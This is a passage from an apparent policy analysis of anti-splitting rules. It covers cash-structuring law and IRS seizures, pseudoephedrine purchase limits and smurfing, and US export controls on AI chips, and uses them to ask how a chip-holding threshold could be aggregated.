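In *MacPherson* the pattern spanned three banks, and none of them could see all of it, so prosecutors had to combine the records. Forty caches of exactly 16 H100s would look just as deliberate if someone could establish that one holder controlled them all. A bank may have a similar problem with money orders that a customer bought elsewhere. FFIEC tells banks to look for consecutively numbered money orders that total less than $10,000, or for the same handwriting on money orders from many places.

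### Three customers

Suppose a shopkeeper's insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the way to the bank, so she deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday. She is not structuring, even if she knows about the reporting rule, because she would make the same two trips if the rule did not exist. Ginsburg's shop owner, by contrast, splits her cash because of the report.

The two women's deposits look identical on paper. The insured shopkeeper's bank may become suspicious, but it need not report her for the amounts alone. FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified this in October 2025, according to *What is Structuring in Banking?*, a guide from the software vendor Sphinx. If a prosecutor charged her, the insurance policy would be her best evidence. Her defense would be weaker if she had made the same deposits before taking out the policy. The statute does not specify what happens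 if she has both reasons.

The next customer arrives with $12,000, learns from the teller that the bank must report the deposit to the government, and deposits $9,500 instead. Under the wording of the regulation, this is structuring even if he keeps the other $2,500 at home, because a single transaction below the threshold is enough if its purpose is evasion. Two earlier cases depended on what the customer had heard. In the first, which the Second Circuit recounted in *Taylor*, a customer named Gibbons asked for one cheque of more than $52,000, learned that the bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and asked for six smaller cheques instead. The appeals court upheld his conviction.

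Baydoun, the defendant in the other case, brought in $16,700. The teller told him only that she would have to fill out a "form" for a deposit above $10,000. He deposited $3,000, then the rest over the next two days. The appeals court found no evidence that he meant to deprive the government of anything, because nobody had told him the form was a government report. The Second Circuit left open in *MacPherson* whether it would have agreed. A teller who explains the rule clearly thus makes a later prosecution easier, but may also give the customer the idea of splitting the deposit.

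The last case is a courier who carries cash for someone else and knows nothing about reports. She lacks the knowledge and the purpose, so she commits no offence, although the person who planned her trips may. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar defence in *United States v. Thomas* (2018, published on FindLaw). Ashley Thomas had made 34 withdrawals of less than $10,000 in California, totalling more than $200,000. Other people put the money into her accounts, and she withdrew nearly the same amounts a day or two later. Two of the three judges found no evidence that she had chosen the amounts or knew the reason for them. Others making similar transfers had not heard about the reporting rule either. The court reversed her structuring convictions.

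The third judge would have upheld them. Thomas had opened two new accounts shortly before the first trip, used 28 branches, and given a teller and a tax agent false and inconsistent explanations. *Thomas* is an unpublished memorandum ruling, which carries little weight as precedent. It still shows a weakness in offences based on purpose, because a pattern is evidence only against the people who designed or understood it. An organiser who tells couriers as little as possible protects them from conviction and leaves investigators with fewer people to press for information.

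### Asking the defendant to explain

Australia relies less on what was in the customer's mind. Transactions of A$10,000 or more must be reported, and section 142 of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 makes it an offence to split them to avoid a report. The High Court of Australia described two conditions for the offence in 2019. The person must be a party to at least two transactions below the threshold, or cause someone else to be. It must also be reasonable to conclude that the person arranged them for the "sole or dominant purpose" of avoiding a report. A 1988 Act had already used the same two elements, according to a 2006 case on Queensland Judgments.

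An American jury must be sure that the defendant intended to evade the report. Under the Australian wording, a jury decides whether it is reasonable to conclude this from how the transactions took place. The defendant can then avoid conviction by proving a different main purpose. In the text published by Sydney Criminal Lawyers as *Section 142 Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act*, this is a "legal burden", which in Australian criminal law means the defendant must show that the innocent explanation is more likely than not. The maximum prison sentence is five years, the same as for the basic American offence. Parliament has amended the Act since 2019, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check section 142 in the Australian Government's compilation of the *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006*, dated 4 June 2026.

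Under the Australian design, the insured shopkeeper could produce her policy, and her defence would probably succeed if insurance was her main reason. Without paperwork, she might be convicted for failing to disprove a purpose that an American prosecutor might be unable to prove. The man who deposits $9,500 once and keeps the rest at home would not be guilty, because the offence requires at least two transactions. The courier, if she knew nothing, would be at greater risk than in the United States. Her 34 withdrawals could make evasion a reasonable conclusion, and she would then have to prove that she had no such purpose. That would be hard, because the people who sent her have good reason to stay silent.

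South Africa uses a wider purpose test and does not shift the burden in this way. Section 64 of its *Financial Intelligence Centre Act, 2001*, as published by acts.co.za, covers anyone who conducts two or more transactions with the purpose, "in whole or in part", of avoiding a reporting duty. That wording would settle the question the American statute leaves open. A shopkeeper who split her cash mainly because of her insurance and partly to avoid the report would be guilty in South Africa but not in Australia.

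## Have the financial rules worked, and at what cost?

In the year to September 2025, banks and other financial institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, about 59,000 a day, and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Car dealers and other businesses filed about 420,000 reports of large cash payments, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators open only a small fraction of the currency reports.

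### What investigators do with the reports

The best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) draws on ten years of filings and a survey of all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to them. Institutions filed more than 167 million currency reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and agencies had opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's search portal by the end of that period. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Through the portal and these systems combined, agencies opened fewer than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

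These percentages measure use only roughly. They include all the reports in a batch download of 5,000 as opened, but exclude reports from which an agent only read a name and account number in the search results.

GAO surveyed agencies and, from the 197 that answered, estimated that 96 per cent had used currency reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91 per cent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Investigators mostly search the reports for someone they already suspect, hoping to find an unknown account or the name of the person who carried a business's cash, so a database can be useful even if nobody ever looks at most of its entries. But an estimated 90 per cent of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 per cent could have done so about as efficiently.

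Currency reports rarely start a case. FinCEN's review gives figures for IRS criminal investigators, who track this more closely than most agencies. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 per cent of their new investigations began with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3 per cent began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 per cent with a currency report, so currency reports started about 1 per cent of all their new investigations. Suspicious activity reports are more likely to start a case because someone at the bank has already decided that something looks wrong.

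Institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The number of reports is lower because one report can list several kinds of activity. GAO gives more than 500,000 structuring reports for 2023, roughly one in nine of all suspicious activity reports that year. Agencies opened structuring reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022, though some were repeat visits to the same report.

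### Why nobody can count the missed splits

The half-million reports cover only the splitting that banks noticed or suspected. A customer who varies the amounts, uses several banks and waits a few days between visits may not trigger a report of either kind. Calculating the share of splitting that banks detect would require knowing how much splitting there is, and undetected cases look like ordinary deposits.

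Trends in the number of reports don't help much in judging whether the rules work. If structuring reports doubled, customers might be splitting more deposits, software might have improved, or banks might have become more cautious. Bankers told GAO that automated systems had increased the number of currency reports by finding more deposits to add together. Investigators could in principle take a random sample of customers who make small deposits and find out why, but they would have to question thousands of people whom nobody suspects. Even then, the purpose would often remain unclear, as the court cases show.

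This also makes deterrence hard to measure. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. Many added that these changes make criminals easier to catch in other ways. That is plausible, since MacPherson was convicted on the pattern of his deposits. But these are the opinions of people who rely on the reports, and they don't show how many launderers gave up or found an easier route.

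### Seizing lawful money

The harm done by enforcement is easier to document. The government can take structured cash through civil forfeiture, a court action against the property rather than its owner. To win, it only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. Agents can seize the money before then with a warrant based on probable cause, which is an even lower standard.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who oversees the IRS, examined how agents had used this power. Auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized assets through a civil process in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, mainly because of structuring.

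| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Did not fit the review's criteria | 5 |
| Could not tell where the money came from | 23 |
| Illegal source, or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Legal source, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Legal source, with no sign of any offence except structuring | 231 |

The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases, and it was lawful in 252 of them, or 91 per cent. In the 231 cases with no other offence, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

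The 91 per cent describes only the cases that the IRS chose to pursue in this way, so it can't be applied to everyone who splits deposits. It also rests on the absence of evidence of other crimes in the files, and agents who settled a case quickly had little reason to look for any. Most owners were not clearly innocent of structuring either. In 141 of the 229 cases with interview records, the owner knew that deposits above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted staying below that amount on purpose. TIGTA mainly objected that the IRS's own manual describes seizure as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, and these owners were not running any.

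The agents relied mainly on patterns of deposits. Of 235 sets of documents the auditors could check, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also included transactions above $10,000, and in 87 the bank had added up same-day transactions and filed a report anyway, much as Taylor's credit union did. Only six contained evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure.

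Agents conducted most interviews after the seizure, so the judge who approved the warrant had not heard the owner's explanation. In 54 cases the auditors considered that explanation reasonable, for example that an insurance policy limited how much cash the business could carry. In 43 of these, they found no evidence that agents had taken it into account. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

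The agencies involved could also profit from the seizures. Forfeited money goes into a Treasury fund, and police forces that help with a case can ask for up to 80 per cent of the proceeds. By September 2015 the government had kept $57.5 million from civil structuring seizures made since fiscal 2012, and had approved $25.3 million of it for other agencies, nearly all state and local.

### The reforms of 2014 and 2019

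In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawful money solely because its owner had structured it. JD Supra quotes Commissioner John Koskinen as allowing such seizures in "exceptional circumstances" if a senior official approved. The New York Times published an investigation into the seizures the same month, and the Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and it fell to 22 in fiscal 2015.

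Starting in June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back. It had received 454 petitions by the time TIGTA published its review. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports the reply of Richard Weber, who led the agency's criminal investigators. He maintained that the investigators had never broken the law, because the law does not distinguish between money from lawful and unlawful sources.

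The IRS could have reversed its policy at any time, so members of Congress tried to make the limits permanent. They reintroduced the RESPECT Act in April 2017 (Money Laundering News, 2017), and the Taxpayer First Act of 2019 put limits into law. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to conceal some other crime. The agency must try to notify owners within 30 days, and owners can ask for a prompt court hearing. The Act restricts only seizures by the IRS, so prosecutors can still bring charges for splitting lawful cash.

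### Reporting to be on the safe side

Banks risk a penalty if they fail to file a report, but rarely suffer for filing an unnecessary one. Filing in doubtful cases as protection against regulators is called defensive reporting. FinCEN's penalties for fiscal 2025 totaled more than $1.3 billion, and TD Bank was one of only three institutions penalized.

A bank may exempt certain low-risk businesses from currency reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more risk than filing. The aggregation rule adds to the work. One large bank asks for the details of anyone who brings in $500 or more, in case later deposits take the day's total above $10,000. Three other large banks read the rule differently and collect no details below $10,000. Aggregation can also make reports unwieldy. One bank described currency reports that named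 more than 750 people and businesses, and some investigators said that such reports combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace.

Inflation has made the problem worse. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, when that sum was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and has never raised it. If the threshold had risen with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer currency reports in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65 per cent.

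How much money this would save is disputed. Using FinCEN's estimates, GAO calculated that each report costs about $3.40, but some banks put the cost between $10 and $81 because several employees may check each report. At 2025 volumes, the annual cost would be about $73 million using the lowest figure and $1.7 billion using the highest.

A higher threshold would not neatly separate useful reports from useless ones. In 2023, agencies opened about 3.4 per cent of reports above $50,000 and 2.2 per cent of those below. Because small reports are so numerous, most of those that agencies opened were for $20,000 or less.

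### Proposals to change the rules

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce defensive reporting by issuing guidance that amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. They also said that a bank need not record its reasons for deciding not to file.

The following April, FinCEN (2026) proposed broader changes to the anti-money-laundering programmes that banks, casinos and other institutions must run. The proposed rule would carry out parts of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, under which institutions should devote more attention to higher-risk customers. It would also give FinCEN a larger role in supervising the institutions. The comment period closed on 9 June.

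The proposal did not change the $10,000 threshold. At a hearing in July 2026, members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it. She replied that senior Treasury officials were discussing the matter (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The Treasury was due to send Congress a review of the threshold by January 2022, but lawmakers were still waiting for it in September 2026, according to PYMNTS.

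A House bill, like the Senate's STREAMLINE Act, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A committee approved it in January by 30 votes to 24 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), so there is less agreement on raising the threshold than the July hearing might suggest. The bill's sponsor, Barry Loudermilk, says it would reduce the burden on banks by 60 to 80 per cent (Office of Rep. Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*). Based on GAO's estimates, the number of currency reports could plausibly fall by that much, but banks would still have to watch for suspicious activity.

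FinCEN has also dropped several plans for cryptocurrency. The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026) reported in October that one would have required a report once transfers involving privately held wallets totaled more than $10,000 in 24 hours. Another would have required reports on "mixing", defined so broadly that it could include splitting a transaction to obscure its amount. FinCEN accepted that this might discourage legitimate activity. In November it abandoned a plan to lower the threshold for collecting information on cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). The main exception to this trend is FinCEN's order for the southwest border.

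### Is the system worth its cost?

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should abolish the whole system. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) contrasts the volume of filings with the few IRS investigations they start. The figure of 275 is slightly too low because it appears to count only cases that began with suspicious activity reports. Applying FinCEN's percentages to his own estimate of 2,631 investigations a year gives about 308, including about 28 from currency reports. The correction hardly affects his argument. He also cites an estimate that institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance, but this covers far more than currency reports.

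Anthony also objects on privacy grounds. He argues that if the reports mainly help once investigators have a suspect, investigators could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. Privacy groups told GAO that the rules also burden people who depend on cash, including those on low incomes. Bankers described customers who split a deposit to avoid giving their personal details. The bank must then consider filing a suspicious activity report, which contains those details and describes the customer's behaviour.

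Law enforcement agencies reply that the reports save time and contain details that bank records may lack. The IRS points out that almost 89 per cent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one filing. That figure is hard to judge without a comparison group, because filings cover so many lawful businesses. Currency reports for 2023 alone identified nearly 11 million business customers. The FBI's count of 5,957 arrests "tied to" filings also doesn't show whether the filings made any difference.

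An estimated 76 per cent of agencies said that a higher threshold would hurt their work. One reason is that, as federal investigators told GAO, it could become harder to prove that a person suspected of structuring knew about the threshold. In *MacPherson*, reports on the defendant's earlier withdrawals helped to show such knowledge, and fewer people would have a history of reports if the threshold were $30,000.

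The best-supported benefit of the rules is that they give investigators records to search once they have a suspect. The evidence that routine reports of large transactions reveal unknown criminals is weak. The rules may also deter crime, but nobody has measured this effect.

### Lessons for other anti-splitting rules

A chip registry could be worth keeping even if inspectors looked up only 3 per cent of its entries, provided it quickly showed what a suspected cheat owned. It would be less likely to identify cheats on its own. Suspicious activity reports start far more cases than currency reports do, so a rule for chips would probably also need people who can recognise an odd purchase or customer and are required to report it.

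The IRS seizures show the risk of punishing people for a pattern of small amounts alone. A company with 16 H100s in each of five offices may be avoiding a limit, or it may have five offices for ordinary reasons, so the pattern justifies asking questions but not punishment. The IRS often seized money before interviewing the owner so that nobody could move it. Chips can also be moved, but an authority could order the company to keep them in place while it investigates. The authority should not earn money from what it confiscates.

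Any fixed threshold also needs a date for review. Inflation has gradually made the cash threshold stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. Congress has been waiting since 2022 for the review of that threshold it ordered by law. Better algorithms would make a chip threshold looser, since 16 chips could train a more capable model each year.

Chips have one advantage for measurement because few factories make them. An authority could estimate how many are missing by comparing the number sold with the number declared. It could also inspect a random sample of small holders from the start. Together, these checks could show whether enough chips were missing to matter, though neither would show why a particular owner had split up a stock of chips.

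## Do anti-splitting rules already exist for physical goods, including chips?

Since 2006, US law has limited how much pseudoephedrine a person may buy, and some buyers soon learned to split their purchases. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold remedies and a main ingredient of methamphetamine made in small illegal laboratories. US export law also forbids splitting orders, and several of its rules on AI chips consider who owns the company placing an order. The evidence on pseudoephedrine is better because the authorities count the laboratories they find.

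### Cold medicine

Under the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, a shop may not sell one customer more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day, however many purchases the customer makes. Customers may not buy more than 9 grams in 30 days across all shops. Nine grams is about 366 ordinary tablets, enough for six weeks at the highest recommended dose, so the limit hardly affects people with colds. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and have them sign a log.

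A shop can apply the daily limit from its own log. To apply the monthly limit, it would need to know what the customer had bought elsewhere, which a paper log can't show. Banks have the same problem when a customer spreads cash over several of them.

The number of laboratories fell sharply at first. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) examines police seizures of laboratories, dump sites, chemicals and glassware, which it calls lab incidents. Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* lists the national totals from that study:

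| Year | Lab incidents |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,131 |
| 2004 | 24,155 |
| 2007 | 6,951 |
| 2010 | 15,314 |
| 2011 | 13,530 |

Meth lab incidents began to fall after states, and then Congress, restricted sales of pseudoephedrine, which is used to make meth. After 2007 the number of incidents more than doubled in three years. GAO attributed the rise to producers learning to make the drug in smaller batches and recruiting groups of people who each bought the legal amount. Police called the group buying smurfing, a term already used for what drug couriers did at banks. According to PBS's *Meth at the State Level*, some buyers also used several fake identity cards.

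The totals exaggerate the recovery somewhat, because police can find more laboratories without there being more methamphetamine if each laboratory makes less. But the totals clearly show that the limits did not keep the ingredient away from producers for long.

Some states replaced the paper logs of pseudoephedrine sales with a shared electronic system. A clerk enters the customer's identity, and the system adds up that customer's purchases at every participating shop and can block a sale that would exceed the limit. American banks have nothing similar for cash. The tracking helped enforce the limits, but the number of lab incidents did not fall. GAO attributed this to smurfing (Houck 2013, *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*).

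Suppose a producer wants 90 grams a month. He can buy only 9 himself, and the electronic system stops him if he tries to buy more in another town. If he pays nine other people to buy as well, the system records ten customers who have each obeyed the law. He could also do it alone with ten convincing identity cards. The system adds up purchases by person and does not connect people buying for the same producer. A bank must at least ask on whose behalf a customer is depositing a large sum, whereas a pharmacy's log records only the person at the counter.

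Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a doctor's prescription for any amount of pseudoephedrine. GAO found that this approach "appears to have contributed to reductions in lab incidents", as quoted in Drug Store News' *GAO issues report on the impact PSE sales restrictions have* (2013). The burden on doctors and pharmacies seemed small. GAO could not determine how much consumers lost by having to see a doctor or buy a different remedy.

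Oregon's evidence is weaker than it looks because its prescription rule began in 2006, when incidents were already falling across the country. Occupational Health & Safety's *Prescription-only Pseudoephedrine Approach Working, GAO Reports* (2013) accordingly describes the two states as having reduced incidents or maintained an earlier decline. Mississippi is the more useful case because its rule began in 2010, after national numbers had risen again. Two states are still a small sample. Since 2010, legislators elsewhere had introduced bills on the subject in 18 states, but only Oregon and Mississippi had a prescription rule when GAO published its study.

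The stricter rule covered only part of Missouri, where many areas required a prescription for pseudoephedrine but others still allowed over-the-counter sales. The state had more methamphetamine laboratory seizures than any other, and the number fell only from 2,096 in 2011 to 1,958 in 2012, as Missourinet's *Despite tougher laws, smurfing continues to be a problem in Missouri* (2013) reported. The Highway Patrol thought the stricter laws might be deterring some production, but smurfing continued. The state's attorney general put up posters in pharmacies discouraging people from buying for others.

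### Export orders of limited value

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Its control list has an entry for each kind of good, and some entries set a dollar value below which an exporter may ship to most countries without a licence. This exception is called LVS, for shipments of limited value.

The exception gives buyers a reason to split a large order into several small ones. BIS forbids this in section 740.3 of the export regulations, which states that "Orders may not be split to meet the applicable LVS dollar limits." Exporters and buyers also may not "structure or adjust orders" to fit the limits. The same section adds a yearly cap that applies regardless of purpose. In one calendar year, exports of goods under a single entry to the same consignee (the person or company that receives them) may not exceed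 12 times the dollar limit.

The limit differs from entry to entry. The law firm Tucker Arensberg uses $5,000 as its example in Tucker Arensberg's *The LVS License Exception*, which makes the yearly cap $60,000. A foreign laboratory that buys measuring equipment from one American exporter would then face these results:

| What the laboratory orders | Licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 of equipment in one order | Yes | The order exceeds $5,000 |
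| The same equipment, written up as four orders of $4,500 | Yes | The buyer has split one order |
| One order of $4,500, sent in two boxes | No | The order was within the limit before anyone divided it |
| $4,900 of equipment every month, as the need arises | No | The year's total is $58,800 |
| A thirteenth order of $4,900 in December | Yes | The total would reach $63,700 |

The second and fourth cases can be hard to tell apart. A laboratory that knew in January that it wanted $58,800 of equipment could place monthly orders and claim that each need had just arisen. BIS would have to show otherwise, and would face the same difficulty as the prosecutors in *Taylor*. But even if BIS failed, the cap would limit the laboratory to $60,000 of equipment that year.

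Using several shipping agents doesn't help the laboratory avoid the cap, because BIS counts everything that reaches the same final recipient. Other ways of avoiding it are easier. Goods under different entries have separate totals. Section 740.3 also doesn't provide for counting sister companies together, or give an exporter a way to learn what other exporters have sold to the same customer.

The exception would do little for anyone hoarding accelerators, because a single H100 costs about $30,000, six times the limit in the example.

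### A yearly allowance for each owner

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader set of chip controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, but one of its exceptions let small quantities through without a licence. The US Census Bureau's notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, described these quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

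Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, each buyer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million in a calendar year, or roughly 1,700 H100s. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,800.

Two features made this allowance harder to split than the one for limited-value shipments. BIS counted deliveries from all exporters together, through any number of intermediaries, and it defined the "ultimate consignee" as the parent company with ultimate ownership of the chips. If four subsidiaries of one parent, in four countries, each ordered 1,000 H100s, each order would be below the limit. But BIS would treat the four as one buyer, which could receive only about 1,700 of the 4,000 chips without a licence.

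An exporter could not see what its competitors had sold to the same parent, so the system depended on declarations. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not already received its full allowance that year. The exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days and notify BIS before shipping 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The buyer had to notify BIS when it reached the limit. Sales through distributors did not qualify, so there was one less layer of companies to track. BIS could have used these notices to add up deliveries itself, although much of the information would have come from the buyers.

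The allowance limited yearly deliveries but not the buyer's total stock. A company could take 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January, and could have 5,100 after three years. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, cap the total that a state may hold in exempt small quantities. A company headquartered in one of the countries the rule favoured could also count chips against the allowance of the customer who would operate them. This suited cloud providers but gave them a reason to find as many separate customers as possible.

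Even one year's allowance is more than a hundred times the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. BIS wanted to keep a buyer from assembling the thousands of chips needed for the most advanced models, so it could ignore much larger stocks.

The allowance was never tested in practice. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left the text in the regulations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the small-quantity exception. BIS stated in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

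### Lighter review below 1,000 chips

The Trump administration considered a replacement based on the size of the purchase. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Commerce Department officials drafted a regulation that would have required permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. According to TrendForce, shipments of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which are faster than the H100, would have had a quick review, and some would have been exempt.

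Larger buyers would have faced more conditions. Those in a middle tier would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

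A threshold of 1,000 chips per shipment would have encouraged a buyer who wanted 5,000 to place five orders, unless officials added the orders together. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) reported that approval would have depended partly on how much computing power each end user wanted, so officials might have done this. A company with 150,000 chips in each of two countries might also have stayed below the top tier, which applied to chips that a single company owned in one country.

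The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for comment. An official said it had only ever been a draft. A former official told reporters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. The rule BIS issued in November has no such tiers based on order size and depends mainly on where chips go and who uses them.

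### Subsidiaries abroad

Export controls on chips also have to deal with companies that buy through a subsidiary in another country. Suppose a Chinese technology firm may not import a certain accelerator into China, so its Malaysian subsidiary orders the chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A rule based only on the delivery address would treat this as a sale to Malaysia.

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This test is much simpler than FinCEN's for companies that share an owner. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary is covered even if it has its own managers, accounts and offices.

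The Diffusion Rule accidentally made this requirement uncertain. For the most powerful chips, BIS had moved the 2023 requirement into the section that set out the new worldwide licensing. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements in May 2025, exporters could not be sure whether the older one, now in the same section, still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that it did, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

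Accounts differ on how much got through in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that an unknown number of NVIDIA's best chips may have reached Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia over almost a year. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported a possible gap of 18 months, but said Trump administration officials disputed that there was one.

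Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a claim that Chinese firms acquired hundreds of thousands of chips in this way. It suggests these purchases could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. That is possible, but data centres in Malaysia were also buying chips to rent to Chinese customers, and shipment figures don't show how much of the rise came from each.

In the guidance, BIS allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they had already received, until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) interprets this as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence. A company that bought chips through a subsidiary while the rules were in doubt could therefore keep using them, at least for now.

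Another BIS rule is based on ownership shares instead of headquarters. BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that face special restrictions, and in September 2025 it extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule adds listed firms' stakes together, so two firms with 25 per cent each are enough. American banks do not add stakes together when they apply their 25 per cent test to a customer's owners. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

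### Chips that the customer only rents

A company can also use AI chips without owning any. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the best chips rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. Any rule that adds up only the chips a company owns would miss the ones it rents.

The November 2026 American rule on renting AI computing power counts several sites as one if they are linked. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent are in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The total includes computing power spread across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources,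 balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Chinese firm rents 700 H100s at each of three sites. Each site provides about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold. If the sites share workloads, the total is 33 million and the chips need a licence. If the firm rents from three unconnected operators, the definition doesn't link the sites, and each stays below the threshold. The firm would have trouble training one large model this way, but it could run trained models for its customers or do many smaller experiments.

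Lawyers' descriptions leave it unclear whether different customers count together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies" from the restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refer to a single company. Three unrelated Chinese firms each renting 300 H100s at one site would put it over the threshold if their 900 chips were counted together, but the site would be well below it if each firm were counted separately.

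The rule still applies to renting through an intermediary and to data centres converted to this use after the chips arrive. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up to be among the main subjects of comment, and advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

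BIS also maintains that renting to Chinese firms had needed a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier data centres "contestable", and many operators had understood the law differently. With both this rule and the subsidiary rule, BIS told companies afterwards that a restriction they had doubted was already in force. That makes it hard to prove that anyone broke either rule deliberately.

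### Which designs held?

Requiring a prescription for any amount has the strongest record, although the evidence comes from two states. A producer gains nothing by recruiting ten people to buy small amounts, because each of them needs a doctor's approval. BIS now similarly requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. The exception for small quantities no longer applies there.

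Requiring a licence for every accelerator would burden the small owners whom Scher and colleagues' threshold spares. The March 2026 draft would have come close to requiring this for exports, but it did not survive two weeks of review by other agencies.

Shared records stopped individuals from collecting pseudoephedrine at many shops but failed against groups. Recruiting a group to hide chips would be harder. A drug producer hands each recruit enough money for a few boxes of tablets. Someone hiding 16,000 H100s in 1,000 caches would have to entrust each recruit with about $500,000 of equipment, and any of them could sell it or talk to the authorities. Splitting the chips among companies would be easier, because one person can own a thousand companies or hold them through a few trusted associates.

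A cap per ultimate owner is meant to stop buyers from splitting purchases among subsidiaries, and the Diffusion Rule's allowance was the most complete version for chips. It never operated, so we can judge it only by its design. It would have worked only if buyers told the truth about who owned them, or if BIS could check. The pharmacies had a reliable running total for each customer but didn't know who would end up with the tablets. A combined system would need a running total like the pharmacies', kept for each ultimate owner instead of each buyer.

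## What should a rule for chips add together?

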